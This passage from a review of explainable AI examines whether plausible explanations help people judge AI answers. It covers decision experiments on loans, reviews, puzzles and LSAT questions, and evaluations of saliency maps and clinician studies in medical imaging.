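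Their main objection concerns misleading explanations, meaning plausible explanations of wrong answers. Suppose a credit model is right on 80 of 100 files. Its explanations look plausible on 72 of those 80 and on 6 of the 20 it gets wrong. An officer who follows the model only when the explanation looks plausible follows it on 78 files, and it is right on 72 of them, or 92 per cent. Now suppose the vendor improves the explanations until all 100 look plausible. The officer then follows the model on every file, so it is right only 80 per cent of the time and she accepts all 20 of its mistakes instead of 6. The explanations get better ratings, but she can no longer use them to spot errors.

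Jin and colleagues add that plausible explanations can raise trust in single decisions and still damage trust in the whole system, because users will eventually find mistakes that came with convincing reasons. The prediction is reasonable, but testing it would require following the same users for a long time. Miller says the field needs more long-term studies of trust.

The case for plausible explanations is that people cannot use explanations they find implausible. An officer who cannot make sense of an explanation will probably ignore it and may also reject a good recommendation. Consistent with this, Palod and colleagues found that people accepted 86.7 per cent of answers when they found the chain of thought helpful and 35.6 per cent when they did not, although some may have called it unhelpful because they already doubted the answer. Supporters also point out that people judge one another's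 explanations by how reasonable they sound, and that a model with humanlike reasons may have learned better features.

This argument shows only that an explanation has to be intelligible, which is a weaker requirement than plausibility. The earlier saliency map that highlighted the hospital's name, for example, is easy to understand, and it exposes the model's fault because it is implausible. Jin and colleagues also argue that people can understand explanations they do not find plausible. If an expert wrongly rejects a good recommendation because the model has found a pattern she did not know about, evidence of the model's accuracy on similar cases would help her more than a more familiar-sounding reason.

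A more modest proposal is to use plausibility only to choose between equally faithful explanations. This would often be harmless, but it could hide discrimination. In the bank example with two missed payments, either one was enough for a refusal, and an applicant might find one easier to recognise. But suppose a model refuses anyone who has missed a payment and also refuses all women. For a woman who has missed a payment, both reasons are true and each is sufficient. An explanation that gave only the missed payment, because it is the more plausible reason, would be true but would not reveal that the model also refuses all women.

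Jin and colleagues would keep plausibility as an intermediate measure. They want developers to aim for explanations that are more plausible when the decision is better, so that wrong answers come with reasons that look wrong. If helpfulness ratings are a fair guide to plausibility, the explanations in Palod and colleagues' experiment did poorly by this standard. Their published percentages imply that the AI was right in about 55 per cent of cases where people found the chain of thought helpful, and in 44 per cent of cases where they did not. For the one-sided arguments, the figures were 51 and 47 per cent, so the helpfulness ratings were almost useless for predicting whether the answer was right.

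## Do explanations help people decide better?

People can find an explanation helpful even when it does not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. To learn whether explanations improve decisions, researchers therefore have to count how many decisions people get right. In most experiments that do this, people decide better when they see an AI's answer, but adding an explanation makes little further difference. The exceptions give some idea of when an explanation is useful.

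### Measuring the effect on decisions

An explanation helps loan officers decide better if those who see it with the AI's answer are more accurate than those who see only the answer. Comparing the first group with officers who have no AI would not separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the answer.

Two other rates show where the accuracy comes from. Agreement is the share of the AI's right answers that people accept. Recovery is the share of its wrong answers that people replace with the right one. If the AI is right in a share r of cases, then

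accuracy = r × agreement + (1 − r) × recovery

Suppose a credit model is right on 80 of 100 files. Officers who see only its answers accept 72 of the 80 right ones and correct 8 of the 20 wrong ones, so they are right on 80 files. With explanations, they accept 76 of the right answers and correct 4 of the wrong ones, so they are again right on 80. A study that reported only accuracy would find no effect, even though the officers now accept four more wrong answers and reject four fewer right ones.

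With or without explanations, these officers do no better than the model alone. Researchers call it complementary performance, or synergy, when a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. To beat the model, officers have to correct more mistakes than they introduce, which gets harder as the model improves. If the model gets 95 of 100 files right and an officer corrects two of its five mistakes, she beats it only if she changes no more than one right answer to a wrong one.

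### Explanations added to a confidence score

Many early studies reported that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, looked at eight of them, on tasks such as predicting loan defaults and house prices. People working with the AI did not outperform the AI alone in any of the eight. In one study, people detected fake hotel reviews with 51.1 per cent accuracy on their own and 74.6 per cent with the AI's help. The AI alone scored 87.0 per cent, so people could have improved more by copying its answers.

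Bansal and his co-workers picked test questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that they could tell good judgment from copying the AI. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the LSAT questions. Participants earned money for each right answer and bonuses for high overall scores.

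The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence score. Other groups also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was highlighted words or phrases, chosen either by LIME or by one of the researchers. For LSAT questions, it was a short argument that the researchers adapted from a preparation book or wrote themselves.

On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time. When they saw the AI's answer and confidence, they were right 89 per cent of the time, more often than either people or the AI alone. When they also saw highlighted words as an explanation, they were right 88 per cent of the time. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks, even when a person had written them.

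In experiments by Bansal and colleagues, explaining the AI's preferred answer tended to raise people's accuracy on beer reviews and LSAT questions when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong. On book reviews, people who saw explanations were more accurate when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people learned to rely on the AI less because those mistakes were easy to spot.

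They also tried an adaptive explanation, which also gave reasons for the AI's second choice when the AI's confidence was low. People then followed the AI less in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not rise significantly, possibly because people who doubt the AI's answer still have to solve the problem themselves.

Everyone who had AI help also saw the AI's confidence score, so the experiment shows that explanations added little beyond that score. They might still have helped if people had otherwise seen only the AI's answer.

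### The pooled evidence

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. They converted each result to a common scale:

g = (average performance with AI − average performance in the comparison) / standard deviation

People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). These effect sizes include a small correction for sample size.

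The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI did better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and her co-authors describe an experiment that used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. On pictures of birds, people scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI. On fake hotel reviews, they scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so they would have done better to follow the AI every time. A likely reason is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

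Vaccaro and colleagues compared experiments in which the AI gave explanations with experiments in which it didn't, and found no significant difference in results. They suggest that researchers should therefore pay less attention to explanations and more to how people and AI divide the work. Their comparison doesn't fully support this, because the two groups of experiments differed in many other ways and the results varied so much that a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed.

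Their newer analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), did find larger gains over people alone in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). AI agents searched for experiments on generative AI, read the papers and extracted the data, collecting 1,955 results from 420 papers. As before, people working with AI did better overall than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). Only 171 results included the AI's performance alone.

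Vaccaro and colleagues call this finding exploratory and say it does not establish a cause. The experiments with explanations may have used better AI or more suitable tasks. The gains are also relative to people working without AI, so they do not isolate what an explanation adds to the AI's answer. The agents may have made mistakes, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

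A bank that must keep an officer in charge of each decision cannot let the model decide alone, so it may not matter much to the bank if the officer and model together do worse than the better of the two would alone. The bank needs to know whether the officer decides better with the model's answer and an explanation than with the answer alone. Experiments that randomly assign people to one or the other can test this more directly.

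### Visual puzzles

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments. Two used visual puzzles in which people work out the missing panel in a pattern of shapes.

In the first experiment, 27 people answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after also seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a written rationale or a heatmap over the puzzle. Participants were told on screen that the AI had been right about 76 per cent of the time in the past.

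| Stage | Accuracy | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| With the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| With the answer and an explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the answer improved people's accuracy (p < .001), but seeing the explanation did not (p = .960). Their confidence rose only after the explanation (p = .010), and by just 0.2 points. The explanation always came last, so a third look at the same puzzle might have raised confidence by itself. No group had a third look without an explanation.

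People also made poor use of the AI's answers. If the AI was right on about 76 per cent of these puzzles, they would have scored much higher by copying it. Those who started out more confident were less willing to switch to the AI's answer.

The second experiment put 100 people into five groups of 20 and gave each person ten hard puzzles. The AI was right on six, so copying all its answers would have scored 60 per cent. The group without AI got 24.6 per cent right. The other four groups saw the AI's answer, either alone or with a written explanation, a heatmap, or the model's probability for each of the eight options. They got between 53.5 and 60.5 per cent right, with no significant differences among them.

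The groups seemed to differ more in how often they corrected the AI's mistakes. People with written explanations corrected 16.2 per cent (13 of 80), and people with probabilities corrected 37.5 per cent (30 of 80). But the test across all four groups with AI help narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = .055).

The results also call for caution because the groups were correcting mistakes by different models. The language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied the answers for the group with written explanations, while another neural network, DCNet, supplied them for the group with probabilities. The group that saw only answers got half from each. The researchers chose ten puzzles separately for each group so that every group would see six right answers and four wrong ones. The groups may therefore have seen different puzzles, and DCNet's mistakes may simply have been easier to spot.

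Cohen and colleagues also calculated how well selective automation would have performed. Under this rule, the computer keeps DCNet's answer when DCNet's highest probability exceeds its second highest by more than 10 percentage points, and otherwise uses the person's answer. The rule would have been right 69.5 per cent of the time, compared with 60.5 per cent for the people whose answers it used. Selective automation is a promising alternative to explaining every answer, but a calculation on ten puzzles is weak evidence for it.

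### Logic questions

The third experiment gave a very different result. Eighty people, in four groups of 20, each answered ten LSAT questions with help from ChatGPT-5, which got six right.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreement | Recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
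| Explanation by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People given ChatGPT-5's explanations were significantly more accurate than every other group (p < .001), and were the only group to exceed the AI's own accuracy of 60 per cent. They scored 24 points higher than people who saw only answers. By the formula above, 16 of those points came from accepting more right answers and 8 from correcting more mistakes.

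The evidence for better recovery is less secure than the evidence for accuracy. The paper's current version gives the same test statistic, H(3) = 22.30, for both measures. The groups rank differently on the two measures, so an exact match is very unlikely, and one figure is probably a copying error. The differences in accuracy have separate tests to support them, but the differences in recovery do not.

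No group answered the questions without AI, so nobody knows whether the pairs beat people working alone. The expert explanations came from Bansal and colleagues' study, and some of the questions probably did too. In that study's pilot, people without AI got 67 per cent of the LSAT questions right. If Cohen's participants were equally able, the 72.5 per cent would be only a small improvement on working alone, and seeing the AI's answer without an explanation would have made people less accurate. But the two studies recruited different people, and Bansal's team screened participants for ability in its main experiment.

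ChatGPT-5's explanations did better than the experts', perhaps more because of their content than because they came from an AI. The prompt asked for a sentence or two on each of the four options, including how that option related to the argument in the question. Participants saw the text unedited, so they probably got a short analysis of the whole problem, not just a case for one answer.

### A critical claim that outran its data

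An earlier version of Cohen and colleagues' paper drew the broader conclusion that fluent explanations make people more confident and more reliant on AI without improving their decisions, and sometimes make those decisions worse. It called this a "persuasion paradox". Yet that version already reported the logic experiment, in which explanations produced by far the best decisions. It discounted this result because people given explanations still failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes, but people without explanations failed to correct nearly three quarters of them.

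The paper's claims are closer to its data in the current version, which drops the paradox and concludes that the best form of support depends on the task. This version also states that the puzzle groups with AI help did not differ significantly, and it treats selective automation as a benchmark rather than as the most accurate method.

Even the revised conclusion is hard to establish from these experiments, because ChatGPT-5 explained the logic questions and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet explained the puzzles. To show that the task made the difference, the researchers would have to use the same model and the same style of explanation for both.

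### Persuasive explanations

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested how persuasive explanations affect people's decisions. They asked 320 people to predict from a short profile whether a student would pass a course, or whether a person earned more than a certain income. All participants saw GPT-4o's predictions, and three quarters also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

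The researchers had preregistered the prediction that more persuasive explanations would raise reliance and lower accuracy. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.44). Reliance differed significantly (p = 0.03), but the clearest increase came from neutral explanations. Extremely persuasive explanations did not significantly raise reliance, perhaps because exaggerated language put people off, but they did make people take much longer to decide.

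In an exploratory analysis, much of the extra reliance fell on wrong predictions. This helps to explain why accuracy stayed flat, but so does simple arithmetic. GPT-4o was right about 70 per cent of the time. If people accept 5 percentage points more of both its right and its wrong predictions, their accuracy changes by

0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 percentage points

An experiment with 80 people per group could easily miss a change this small. The result is good evidence against a large benefit or large harm from these explanations.

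### Evidence to check against

People may get more use from the material behind an AI's answer than from an explanation of its reasons. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess eight factual claims, such as whether a windmill can ever generate the energy it took to build. A language model judged each claim true or false and was wrong on half of them. Everyone could open two documents that the model had used. One group also saw reasons for the verdict, another saw reasons for the model's uncertainty, and a control group saw only the verdict and a certainty score.

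Participants used 73 per cent of the right verdicts and 36 per cent of the wrong ones, so they could tell right from wrong verdicts fairly well. Explanations made no significant difference to this (p = .164 for overall use). People relied most on the documents. Sixty-four per cent of participants opened both documents for every claim, whereas in earlier studies that offered links to outside sources, only 10 to 28 per cent clicked on them.

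In the control group, 83 per cent opened every document, compared with 55 to 57 per cent of those who saw explanations. Explanations therefore seem to have saved people some reading without making their choices noticeably worse.

Everyone in the experiment had access to the documents, so it cannot show how much the documents reduced overreliance. Participants also chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research, instead of deciding whether a claim was true. Warren and colleagues had adopted this choice after a pilot in which people read the documents and ignored the AI. When the AI was wrong, participants who chose more research avoided its verdict, but the experiment did not measure whether they would then find the right one.

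### The format of written reasoning

The format of an AI's reasoning might also affect how well people find mistakes in it. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people reasoning written by GPT-5 in six formats, including a plain chain of thought, a plan followed by its execution (Plan-and-Solve) and a list of smaller problems solved in order (Least-to-Most). They planted one error in some of the texts and asked people to find it.

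| Format | People who liked it best | False alarms on correct texts | Planted errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chain of thought | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Plan-and-Solve | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Least-to-Most | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer structured formats but are better at checking plain ones. The difference in preference is tiny, at 13 of 50 people (26 per cent) against 11 (22 per cent). Participants also rated the plain chain of thought as the easiest to understand and the one they would rely on most, so their opinions matched their performance fairly well.

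The differences in performance are uncertain. Each format received at most 50 judgments, split between correct and altered texts, and the paper reports no significance tests for these differences. A few answers could account for the gap in false alarms. People also saw the same problem in all six formats, so someone who had worked it out in one could spot the error more easily in the next. The most interesting result, Plan-and-Solve's poor performance on locating errors, needs a larger study.

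### Does an explanation make the answer easier to check?

One proposal that could account for much of this mixed evidence is that explanations are useful if they make answers easier to check. As Lim and colleagues summarise it, Fok and Weld (2024) argue that explanations help only when people can use them to verify the answer, and Vasconcelos and others (2023) argue that people verify only when the effort is low enough. For example, finding a way through a maze may take minutes, but anyone can trace a drawn path in seconds and see whether it crosses a wall.

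Most of the experiments fit the idea that explanations help when they make an AI's answer easier to check. In the visual puzzles, people had to translate a written rationale back into shapes, which may have taken as much effort as solving the puzzle. In the logic questions, they could compare each comment with the argument on the page. People took about 17 seconds to judge each review in Bansal and colleagues' study, so highlighted words could save little effort, and they may have led people to stop reading before a critical last sentence. In the fact-checking study, people opened documents when these were one click away in the same window.

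The expert explanations of LSAT questions fit the proposal less well, because they were short and used the same language as the questions but produced no significant benefit in Bansal's experiment. A defender could reply that these explanations argued for an answer without helping people to test it. But if researchers judge how easy an answer was to check only after they see the results, any result can be made to fit the proposal. None of these experiments varied how easy the answer was to check while keeping the explanation the same. A bank could do this by giving all its officers the same statement, such as "the applicant missed two payments", and linking it to the relevant line of the file for only half of them. If the proposal is right, officers with the link should check more often and correct more of the model's mistakes.

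The proposal also means that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. A comment on a logic question can help someone find the right answer even if it has nothing to do with how the AI chose its answer. Better decisions therefore don't prove that a vendor's explanations are faithful.

Under the proposal, explanations may help with some parts of a lending decision but not others. A loan officer can check a missed payment against the file, but she cannot yet check whether the applicant will default. Participants in Marusich and colleagues' study similarly could not tell for certain from a student's profile whether the student had passed, and explanations did not make them more accurate.

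## What happened when the claims were tested in medicine?

A radiologist can often check an AI's answer against the scan, while a loan officer has no such way to check a prediction of default. If explanations help when they make an answer easier to check, they should have a good chance of helping in medical imaging. Researchers have tested whether heatmaps of scans are accurate enough to rely on, and whether clinicians make better decisions with explanations.

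### Eight saliency methods on chest X-rays

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) defined trustworthiness using four criteria that a saliency method could pass or fail. They trained networks to detect pneumothorax (air around the lung, which can make it collapse) in one public set of 10,675 chest X-rays and pneumonia in another set of 14,863. Both sets include outlines or boxes marking the abnormality.

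For the first criterion, localisation, they compared each map with the marked area, pixel by pixel:

precision = highlighted pixels inside the marked area / all highlighted pixels

recall = highlighted pixels inside the marked area / all pixels in the marked area

The area under the precision-recall curve combines these two figures across every brightness threshold for counting a pixel as highlighted. A perfect map scores 1. To pass, a map had to score higher than an "average mask", a single picture made by averaging the marked areas of earlier patients. A harder test compared the map with a network trained specifically to find the abnormality.

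The second criterion was sensitivity to the model's weights, which Arun and colleagues tested by scrambling the layers as Adebayo and colleagues had done. A method passed if its maps before and after scrambling were less alike than its maps of two different X-rays. The last two criteria were repeatability, which compares maps from two separately trained networks of the same design, and reproducibility, which compares maps from networks of different designs. For these, a method passed if the maps' structural similarity was above 0.5.

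| Method | Localises better than an average mask | Depends on the weights | Repeatable | Reproducible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Neither | Pneumonia only | Neither | Neither |
| SmoothGrad | Neither | Pneumonia only | Neither | Neither |
| Integrated Gradients | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | Neither | Pneumonia only | Neither | Neither |
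| GradCAM | Neither | Both | Pneumonia only | Pneumonia only |
| XRAI | Both | Neither | Both | Pneumonia only |
| Guided Backpropagation | Neither | Both | Pneumonia only | Neither |
| Guided GradCAM | Neither | Both | Both | Pneumonia only |

All eight methods failed at least one criterion on each set of X-rays. XRAI, which highlights whole regions instead of single pixels, was the best at localising. On pneumothorax, it scored 0.224, compared with 0.404 for the network trained to localise. The average mask scored 0.142. It is the same for every patient, yet XRAI was the only one of the eight methods that scored significantly higher. On pneumonia, XRAI scored 0.519, the average mask 0.465 and the trained network 0.596.

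For pneumonia, XRAI's maps from two separately trained networks had a similarity of 0.836, higher than the 0.802 for the outputs of two networks trained to localise. But XRAI failed the weight test on both sets, so its good repeatability results may come more from the X-rays than from the networks.

How well a method does also depends on how the test is scored. On pneumothorax X-rays, the plain gradient failed the weight test and Guided Backpropagation passed, the reverse of what Adebayo and colleagues found on photographs. This may be because noisy maps of different X-rays already have little in common, so scrambling the weights can hardly make them less alike. *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020), a short first version of the study by Arun and colleagues, used rank correlation instead of structural similarity. GradCAM had the most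 similar maps across network designs in that version, but XRAI had the most similar maps in the later one.

### Are the criteria fair?

Saliency maps are designed to show what influenced the network, not to outline abnormalities, and the influence may lie elsewhere in the image. Arun and colleagues give the example of a chest tube, which implies a pneumothorax although much of the tube may lie outside the marked area. If a network has learned to look for tubes, an accurate map will highlight the tube and get a low score. A low score on the localisation test can therefore mean either that the map is bad or that the map is good and the network uses a shortcut. The comparison with a trained localiser is also uneven, because that network learned from the outlines, while the classifiers learned only from yes-or-no labels.

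Arun and colleagues accept that the maps had a different purpose, but reply that clinical researchers use them to show where the abnormality is. The test is fair for that use, though it is a weak test of faithfulness. Their recommendation to train a network to localise abnormalities when clinicians need the location is also fair.

A different objection applies to the repeatability test. Two equally accurate networks may rely on different evidence, as the equally good credit models did, so two different maps can both be correct. Arun and colleagues concede that the maps need not agree, and call agreement an ideal trait. To find out whether the maps were wrong, they would have had to alter the regions each map highlighted and check whether the two networks responded differently. Both objections apply less to the weight test, because a network with random weights has learned nothing for a map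 to show.

### Later tests of heatmaps

Results on localisation are still uneven. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* (2025), a radiologist rated 150 GradCAM heatmaps of three-dimensional scans. He judged that 37 highlighted the slice containing the lesion and none pointed to the lesion's core. The heatmaps explained a standard network that the researchers compared with their own.

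GradCAM did far better on lung tumours in *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026). Across 912 images, its average overlap with outlines drawn by radiologists was 0.72, where

overlap = area inside both the heatmap and the outline / area inside either

A hospital therefore cannot assume that a heatmap will localise well because the same method did so for another disease or network.

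Whether saliency maps match medical criteria can also depend on the source of the images. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* (2023) examined networks that detect glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve. On the researchers' own images of eyes with glaucoma, most maps highlighted the upper and lower parts of the optic disc, as medical criteria would suggest. On images from other sources, the networks became less accurate and the maps no longer matched the criteria. The researchers suspect that the two changes are connected. If so, an unusual map could warn a doctor that the network is less accurate on unfamiliar images, though the researchers acknowledge that the saliency methods may be at fault.

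### A scorecard from FDA scientists

In *Evaluating Explainability* (2026), Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues propose a scorecard for explanations in medical imaging. They work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. The scorecard describes the explanation method, its intended users and its known limits, and reports results on four criteria.

| Criterion | How to score it | Result in the worked case |
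|---|---|---|
| Consistency: similar images get similar explanations | Add noise, rotate the image or lower the radiation dose, then compare the heatmaps | Heatmaps varied notably while the model's accuracy stayed stable |
| Plausibility: the explanation matches what an expert would mark | Measure the overlap between the heatmap and the lesion | Ablation CAM did better than Eigen CAM |
| Fidelity: the explanation reflects what the model uses | Scramble the weights or remove the highlighted region, then compare heatmaps and accuracy | Ablation CAM did better than Eigen CAM |
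| Usefulness: the explanation helps clinicians with their task | Have clinicians do the task with and without it, and compare their performance and speed | Not tested |

In their worked case, Lago and colleagues compared two ways of drawing a heatmap for a network that detects lesions, using 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained a lesion. Because the images were synthetic, they knew exactly where each lesion was and could vary the radiation dose without exposing a patient. Ablation CAM switches off parts of the network and records the effect on its output, whereas Eigen CAM shows the main pattern in the network's activations.

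Some of their evidence on fidelity is hard to interpret. In one pair of examples, they removed the region that each heatmap had marked most strongly and ran the network again. The network's answer stayed the same in both cases, but one heatmap changed a lot and the other only a little. They count the large change as a sign of higher fidelity. The usual deletion test would count against both heatmaps, because removing the region each had marked as most important did not change the answer.

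Lago and colleagues want developers to test consistency, plausibility and fidelity in that order, and to involve clinicians only if the explanation passes all three. This saves clinicians' time, but the plausibility test would reject a faithful heatmap that exposes a fault in the model. Their example is a heatmap that highlights patient information in the background of an image. Testing plausibility early makes more sense if the developer has already shown that the model relies on the lesion, for example by giving it the same synthetic image with and without the lesion.

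The scorecard is not binding, and Lago and colleagues state that the article does not represent FDA policy. They set no pass marks because they think each use needs its own.

### What explanations add for clinicians

Most studies of how useful explanations are in medicine are small. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. The median study had 10 clinicians. The review rated the risk of bias as high in 31 studies and low in only 8, although the counts for its three risk categories add up to 52 rather than 51.

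| Outcome | Studies that measured it directly | Positive | Mixed | No effect or negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 2 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 2 |
| Decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 5 |
| Safety when the AI is wrong | 6 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The count for decisions overstates the benefit of explanations because it includes comparisons with clinicians who had no AI. One of the 23 positive results comes from a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans under three conditions. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time alone, 87.7 per cent with the AI's answer, and 88.5 per cent with both the answer and a saliency map. Most of the gain came from the answer, and the further increase with the map was not statistically significant.

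Another of the stronger studies tested an AI with GradCAM heatmaps in a working emergency department. The 45 physicians did not change their diagnoses, although the model was accurate. This shows that heatmaps do not guarantee that busy doctors will use an AI's advice. The study provides little evidence about the quality of the heatmaps, because the physicians did not act on the predictions either.

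Some of the more favourable results come from studies whose designs made such results almost inevitable. In the lung cancer study, three radiologists improved from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent when they saw heatmaps, but they had already read the same scans once without them. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) tested only cases in which the AI's advice was right, so anything that made clinicians follow the advice more often would also make them more accurate.

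### More confidence but not more trust

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of the explanation from that of the AI's answer. Nine sonographers and a junior obstetric doctor looked at 65 ultrasound images of fetal heads and estimated how far along each pregnancy was. They did this first without AI, then with a model's estimate, and then with the estimate and an explanation, with at least a day between rounds. The model was an adapted ProtoPNet, the network that compares parts of a new image with parts of its training images, and the explanation showed some of these comparisons.

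| Stage | Average error | Confidence (1 to 5) | Estimates within the model's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 23.5 days | 3.18 | 35% |
| With the model's estimate | 15.7 days | 3.33 | 70% |
| With the estimate and an explanation | 14.3 days | 3.39 | 73% |

Seeing the model's estimate greatly reduced the clinicians' errors (p = 0.008), but adding the explanation made no significant further difference (p = 0.6). The model's average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have been more accurate if they had copied its estimates.

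To measure reliance, Nicolson and colleagues calculated how far each clinician moved towards the model:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − model's estimate)

The weight measures how far sonographers moved from their first estimate toward the model's, so one who first guesses 20 weeks, learns that the model says 24 and settles on 23 has a weight of 0.75. The average was 0.65 when sonographers saw the model's estimate and 0.71 after they saw the explanation, not a significant change (p = 0.58). Trust did not rise either. On a five-point scale, agreement with "I trust the algorithm" went from 3.3 to 3.0 and agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" from 2.5 to 3.1, but neither change was significant. Of these measures, only confidence rose significantly (p = 0.014). The rise was tiny, and it may have come from doing the same task for the third time, since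 nobody did a third round without explanations.

With only ten participants, the study could not rule out a useful benefit. The published changes for each person imply a 95 per cent confidence interval from an improvement of about 4.5 days to a worsening of about 1.7 days. Six people became more accurate with explanations, by up to 7.1 days, and four became less accurate, by up to 4.6 days. People who found the explanations helpful tended to improve, but nothing the researchers knew about the participants beforehand predicted who would. Sonographers normally estimate the length of a pregnancy by measuring the fetus, so explanations based on visual resemblance may also have suited them badly.

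These results conflict with clinicians' own expectations. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2026), 79 per cent of the clinicians surveyed agreed that understanding how an AI generates its outputs increases trust. They may be right about explanations they understand, but one of Nicolson's participants found the heatmaps and boxes "very confusing" and often could not relate them to the image.

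Asking clinicians which explanations they like has a similar weakness. In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* (2026), Khan, Adams and colleagues showed 47 neurosurgeons mock-ups of five aids that could accompany an AI's outlines of anatomy during pituitary surgery. Maps of the AI's certainty got the highest average rating, 4.18 out of 5, and saliency maps the lowest, 3.62. The surgeons also rated certainty maps above saliency maps for helping them understand how the AI works, but a certainty map shows only how sure the AI is, not why. The surgeons may reasonably care more about when to doubt an outline than about how the AI drew it.

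### Annotated brain scans

A larger trial, published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, gives more reason for optimism. According to Yesil's (2026) summary, *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, 50 expert radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians each looked for bleeding in 50 head scans. They worked without AI, with the AI's prediction, and with both a prediction and annotations on the scan. The AI was right in 80 per cent of cases.

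When the AI was right, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times as high with the annotated prediction as without AI (95 per cent confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28). A clinician who is right on 80 per cent of scans without AI would be right on about 88 per cent with a correct annotated prediction. Readers rated annotated predictions slightly more useful than plain ones. They did not read the scans significantly faster, perhaps because checking the annotations took time.

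The odds ratio combines the effects of the annotations and the prediction, and it excludes cases where the AI was wrong. The neurosurgeons' results show how much of such a gain can come from the prediction alone. Still, the annotations may well have made the predictions easier to check, because a mark on a scan gives the reader a place to look for the bleed.

The trial also found that clinicians lost more accuracy by rejecting correct advice than by accepting incorrect advice. This may partly reflect the mix of cases, because an AI that is right 80 per cent of the time gives clinicians four times as many chances to reject correct advice as to accept incorrect advice. Even so, an explanation that made clinicians more suspicious of every prediction would have done harm in this trial.

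### When the AI is wrong

Ud Din and colleagues found only six medical studies that directly tested whether explanations reduce the danger of wrong advice. In one, researchers deliberately chose wrong answers to show clinicians, who went along with 86 per cent of them. This alone does not show that the explanations were to blame, since clinicians may also follow wrong advice without them. In another, 28 clinicians assessed breast cancer cases, and more detailed explanations lowered their diagnostic accuracy without affecting their trust.

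The two studies with good results both used explanations designed to prevent overreliance. One presented contrasting explanations, and the other deliberately slowed people down.

Lago and colleagues also cite evidence that misleading output can harm diagnosis. In one experiment, people reading medical images did worse when researchers showed them deliberately incorrect computer-aided marks. Lago and colleagues also cite a randomised study by Jabbour and others (*JAMA*, 2023), which used short descriptions of hospital patients, as evidence that biased AI models and their explanations can lower accuracy.

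*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 57 studies, reports more encouraging evidence. In one experiment it describes, clinicians who saw explanations did better overall at accepting right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (2025), participants diagnosed genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. Their confidence rose after a right AI prediction, by 0.41 points with an explanation and 0.30 without one, and fell after a wrong prediction, by 0.15 with an explanation and 0.06 without one. Good explanations should produce this pattern, but the differences are small and the researchers warn that their standard errors are large.

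### Do clinical trials make explanations unnecessary?

Some critics think medicine should ask for better evidence that the AI works instead of asking for explanations. Nicolson and colleagues report that Ghassemi and others argue that rigorous validation achieves what people want from explainability more directly. Developers would test a model on data from the hospitals that supplied its training data and on data from elsewhere. One of Nicolson's sonographers agreed, saying they needed no further explanation to use the algorithm confidently if it "has been proven to be accurate".

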